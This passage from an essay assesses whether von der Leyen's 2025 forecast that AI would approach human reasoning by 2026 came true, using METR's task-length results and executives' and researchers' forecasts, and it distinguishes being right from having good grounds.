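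METR, whose measurements of task length were among the best evidence available in May 2025, has since tried to test that kind of judgement. It published its new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Newsroom America summarised in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet progress had sped up on tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America puts the doubling time for task length at four months, compared with the seven that METR measured in early 2025.

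The way developers train these models partly explains how AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem in the same autumn that it failed to write one useful test for METR. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and a program rewards the ones that work. This suits proofs and code because a computer can check them quickly. Nobody has a quick check for whether a research direction is promising or an evaluation is worth running. Better training on proofs may therefore do little for judgement, which suggests that fixing a few remaining bugs would not close the gap.

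### Two verdicts

The weak reading was true by the end of 2026. AI had matched or passed specialists on problems in several branches of mathematics and beaten doctors at diagnosing difficult published cases. Either result, together with AI's existing programming ability, would have been enough to satisfy "many reasoning tasks". Critics could overturn this only by showing both that the Lean statements repeatedly misrepresent the theorems and that the diagnosis result disappears when other researchers repeat the test. A better objection is that the weak reading was already nearly true when von der Leyen spoke, which would make hers a correct but easy forecast.

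The strong reading requires AI to be close to human reasoning in every area, and by early December it was false, or at least had no good public evidence behind it. Von der Leyen said "approach", and AI that settles famous open problems is close enough in mathematics. But agents that fail three quarters of one kind of half-day task, and never produce an evaluation that METR can use, are not close to a competent researcher at those things.

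This verdict would change if models scored philosophical arguments as well as people do, if OpenAI's agents did about as well as its staff at both serving code and monitoring, and if METR's staff wanted the tests that models write for them.

Evidence about 2026 could also still come out, because the companies have models and data that outsiders cannot see. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some internal system may have had much more even abilities than the public ones, though this is unlikely.

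Even the people who expect the fastest progress put the decisive step after 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If they are right, the strong reading will have been about a year early, a small error compared with a date of 2050.

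### How the four forecasts did

Of the four people the Commission named, Dario Amodei came closest on the year. He had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and one ability he described, proving unsolved theorems, did arrive that year. Others did not, at least in public. AI that could work alone for weeks and outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields would not have produced OpenAI's 25% result. He said only "could", and later "possibly by 2026 or 2027", so his forecast was still open. Anthropic more firmly expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast had only months left and looked likely to miss, though perhaps not by much.

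Jensen Huang guessed that AI would do well on every test people could imagine by about 2029. By November 2026, models had failed outright on at least one of METR's tests, which was to design an evaluation its staff could use, but they had passed so many other tests that Huang's guess looks cautious, if anything. He had said that AI still struggled with specialist medical exams, but Microsoft's study suggests that it will not struggle with medicine for much longer.

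Sam Altman forecast that agents might join the workforce in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce. He was about right on the technology but early on the effect. OpenAI reported that its researchers' daily work had changed substantially during 2026. Altman's caveats, that an AI engineer would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things, were more accurate than his timing and fit OpenAI's November figures fairly well. His deadline for AGI, January 2029, has not arrived.

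Yoshua Bengio's range starts in about 2028, so nobody can judge it yet, but people can check a reason he gave for it, that AI had begun to speed up AI research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, but it is consistent with Bengio's reason.

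None of the four has had a clear miss on human-level AI, partly because they hedged.

### Being right and having good grounds

Suppose a man buys a used car without inspecting it because the seller promises that it will run for five more years. The car does run that long, so he was right, but he had no good reason to believe it, because the seller would have promised the same about a wreck. If a mechanic had checked the car for him and found nothing wrong, the man's belief would have been reasonable even if the engine had failed a month later.

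Likewise, whether the Commission had good grounds for von der Leyen's claim depends on what it knew on 20 May 2025 and how it had found out. What AI did in 2026, including any proof from October, determines whether the claim came true, but it doesn't change the quality of the Commission's briefing in spring 2025.

There were good grounds for the weak reading when von der Leyen spoke. METR's trend suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person a working day, and researchers' estimates put several easier tasks within reach. A short note with those numbers would have justified "we expect" on the weak reading, but there is no public sign that anyone at the Commission had written one. Most likely, von der Leyen was right but did not base her claim on this evidence, although it was available to her.

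If von der Leyen meant the strong reading, she lacked evidence for her claim when she made it, and it turned out to be wrong. Neither the surveys of researchers nor METR's trend pointed to a better than even chance that it would come true in 2026.

The outcome does tell people something about the sources, however. To go back to the car, suppose the seller's promises keep coming true, even for cars that other dealers had written off. Later buyers should start to listen, although the seller still earns a commission. The reasoning is a simple matter of odds. Suppose that a forecast which was mere marketing had a 10% chance of coming true by luck, and that one which reflected real knowledge had a 50% chance. (Both figures are invented.) One success then multiplies the odds in favour of real knowledge by five:

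0.5 / 0.1 = 5

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had no product to promote, but their forecast for long-standing mathematical problems was 24 years too late. The executives' forecasts were much closer, even though they had a commercial motive. Someone who ignored the executives in 2025 because of that motive would have been less prepared for 2026 than someone who listened but allowed for it.

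Executives' forecasts should still be discounted heavily, because people remember the correct predictions and forget the wrong ones. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025 failed, and Amodei was too early about how much code AI would write. Executives can also spend billions to help make their forecasts come true, so the forecasts are better guides to what their companies are about to attempt than to how well it will work in a hospital or a ministry.

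The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen called her claim inaccurate and unscientific. On the weak reading of the claim, they were wrong to call it inaccurate. AI's performance in 2026 does not rebut their criticism that the claim was unscientific.
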